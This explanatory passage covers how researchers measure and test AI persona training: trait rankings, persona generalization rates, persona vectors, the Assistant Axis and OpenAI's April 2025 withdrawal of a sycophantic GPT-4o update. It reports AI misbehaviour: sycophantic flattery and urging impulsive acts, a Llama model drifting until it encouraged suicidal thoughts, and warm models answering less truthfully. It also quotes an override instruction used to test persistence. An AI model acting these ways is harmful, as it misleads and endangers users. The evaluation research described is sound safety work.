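The scores could distinguish similar characters. The "loving" constitution describes gentle support for all living beings, and the "flourishing" one describes an assistant that tells hard truths for humanity's benefit. Both made Llama less likely to choose undesirable traits such as arrogance, which fell in the rankings even though the constitutions concentrate on desired traits. But the flourishing version moved further towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving version became more contemplative and gentle.

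The three models also became more alike. Before training, Qwen tended to choose methodical and formal traits, Llama colloquial ones and Gemma excitable ones. The average Spearman rank correlation between the models' trait rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and one of about 0 means they are unrelated.

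### What a shift in trait rankings establishes

The rise to 0.87 is good evidence that training changed the models' choices across a wide range of traits. It is weaker evidence that the constitution alone caused the change, because all three models learned from the same larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and may have picked up its general manner along with the loving character. A useful control would compare a Llama trained to be loving with a Qwen trained to be humorous. If their rankings also had a correlation of 0.8, much of the convergence would have little to do with the loving character.

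GLM 4.5 Air also judged which trait each answer showed. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to evaluate models may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend adding human raters and other judges.

The test also differs from ordinary use because it tells the model to adopt one of two traits, which users rarely do. A model might choose "supportive" over "pedantic" every time and still answer in its old tone when nobody mentions traits. Elo scores are also relative, so they cannot show how many ordinary replies have the intended character.

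For that, a developer needs the persona rate, which Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define as the share of sampled responses that show the persona. They trained five models to be sycophantic or to give unsafe advice in one subject, then measured the rate in others. For each pair of subjects, the rates roughly followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

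The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal, so a model that was sycophantic in 60% of its legal answers would be sycophantic in about 60% of its financial ones. Unsafe advice generally spread less, and the line predicted its rate less accurately for a model that the researchers had left out of the fit. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only these two personas, so the developer of an encouraging persona should measure its rate on several subjects that were not in the training data.

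### Testing whether the character lasts

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether users could make a model drop its character. They added instructions to 500 prompts, such as to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its real identity. A separate classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each reply belonged to. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. The trained models kept their character best on average.

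In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no errors, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had skipped the third stage of training.

A model can also keep up a persona when it should drop it, as when a humorous assistant keeps joking about a user's diagnosis after the user asks it to stop. These tests give a model a higher score for staying in character, so a developer needs separate prompts to check that it drops the persona when a user has a good reason to want a plainer manner.

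A classifier may also give exaggerated replies high scores, because a caricature is easy to recognise. When the researchers made Llama sarcastic by steering its internal activity, its reply about vaccines was a long string of hyphenated words in capitals. They therefore had an LLM judge compare pairs of replies for coherence, and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. The trained models won 78% to 94% of the comparisons with steered models. They won about 90% of the comparisons with prompted personas for Llama and Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which is close to even given the margin of error.

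Finally, the researchers ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas and concluded that only the misaligned one performed notably worse. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one, with a standard error of only 1.2 points. The loving versions of Llama and Gemma showed no such drop, so the effect may depend on the model.

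The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained also had an error rate 8.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on TruthfulQA. To test whether warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so further training alone probably does not explain the warm models' extra errors. Across four sets of questions, the gap in error rate between warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user also expressed sadness. A developer who tests a persona only with questions that express no emotion could therefore underestimate the harm.

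### Separating what may change from what may not

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) score the effects of a persona separately from basic reliability. They took real requests in which a user had given the model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and wrote an otherwise identical version of each without the role.

The measures fell into two groups. The first covers reliability requirements, which apply equally with or without a persona. A reply must follow explicit instructions, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences", and must not assert statistics, citations or other specifics without support. The second covers qualities that a role may reasonably change, such as the depth of expertise and whether a plan includes all the necessary steps. A program checked whether replies followed the explicit instructions. An LLM judge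 graded the second group and unsupported specifics, using the same checklists for both versions. These checklists were written from the prompt without the role.

The table shows how adding the persona changed some of the scores, in percentage points of each scale:

| Model | Following instructions | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Expert depth | Complete procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | −0.7 | +19.3 | +16.1 |
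| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +0.9 | +7.7 | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | −1.6 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | −0.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

All eight models tested became much worse at following instructions, while the benefits varied widely and were sometimes substantial. When the researchers added "as a data scientist" to one request about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, the reply's score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The new reply explained how to handle rare cases in the data and warned that large amounts of fluid could endanger patients with brain injuries. Answers also contained slightly more unsupported specifics, but this seems to come from their greater length and elaboration, because the increase disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length.

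These personas came from prompts, but a developer could compare a model before and after persona training in the same way. They would first have to decide which measures may change and set an equivalence margin for the others.

The judge was least reliable at rating whether a reply had the right tone and kept it over several turns, which is what a persona edit is meant to change. Its agreement with human raters was low on tone but high on expert depth. Ji and colleagues therefore use their tone scores only as description. For an encouraging persona, it would be safer to have several people compare old and new replies, and to report how often they disagree.

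### Reading traits from internal activity

A developer with access to a model's internals can measure a trait without grading the text. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and three co-authors represent a trait as a direction in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while producing each word. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula for one layer of the model:

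persona vector = average activation over replies that show the trait − average activation over replies that do not

Researchers obtain the two sets of replies by instructing the model to show the trait and then to avoid it. They can score any later reply by its projection, which measures how far the model's activations lie along the persona vector. They can also strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the activations, which is one form of steering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as a tool for monitoring and controlling traits without retraining.

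Zeng and colleagues tried this with 53 traits in two models and found that it suits some traits better than others. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to act as an "evil" character, so the standard method had no examples to calculate a vector from, and they had to use one from a fine-tuned version of the model. Other traits were already so strong that steering barely increased them. Both models scored at least 70 out of 100 for empathy without steering, which leaves less room to show that training has made them more empathetic.

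It can also be unclear what a vector represents. *Your LLM, Your Style* notes that researchers usually derive these vectors from questionnaires, trait descriptions or the final words of replies, so a vector might encode only the form in which a trait appears. For example, a vector for encouragement could partly measure exclamation marks. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the vectors as a summary of the model's internal representation, not a complete account of the mechanism.

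### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction that separates a model's usual character from all others. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over the roles. They then subtracted this average from the activations of the model's ordinary replies to get the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual assistant character.

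The axis helps track a character through a long conversation. In simulated chats, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away from it when users were distressed or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. A test of single replies to ordinary questions would not have revealed this drift.

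Distance from the usual character only roughly predicts behaviour. A model's position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

A persona edit is supposed to change the model's usual character, so a successful one could look like drift on an axis calculated before training. If the developer recalculates the axis after training, the new character becomes the standard, even if it isn't the one they wanted.

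The axis also varies between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated it separately in 31 languages for a Qwen model. Cosine similarity to the English axis, which would be 1 for an identical direction, ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, while two separate calculations in English had a similarity of 0.97. Lu and colleagues had set a minimum projection, based on English replies, to keep the model in character. The model's ordinary state was below that minimum in all 30 other languages. A developer who used the minimum as a pass mark would therefore conclude that the assistant was out of character in all of them, even if its replies were fine.

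Internal measurements are most useful for choosing which conversations to read, but they cannot replace reading the conversations. If a developer trained a model to raise its projection, the projection would no longer be an independent check.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly to improve the model's default personality. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

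The update had done well in most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on sets of test prompts, including those about behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

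The main warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results. It released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI first attributed the problem to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

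OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to let problems with personality, honesty or reliability block a release even when the A/B results were good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to consider letting volunteers try some updates early. Both accounts date from the first days after the withdrawal, so they record what OpenAI intended but not how well the measures worked.

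The kind of behavioural invariant that would have caught the warm assistant's advice on antibiotics can also test for sycophancy. Brennan and Cheong recommend comparing replies to a calm user with replies to one who pushes back, flatters the assistant or expresses distress. Hands-on testers can help write such tests by pointing out replies that made a model seem off.
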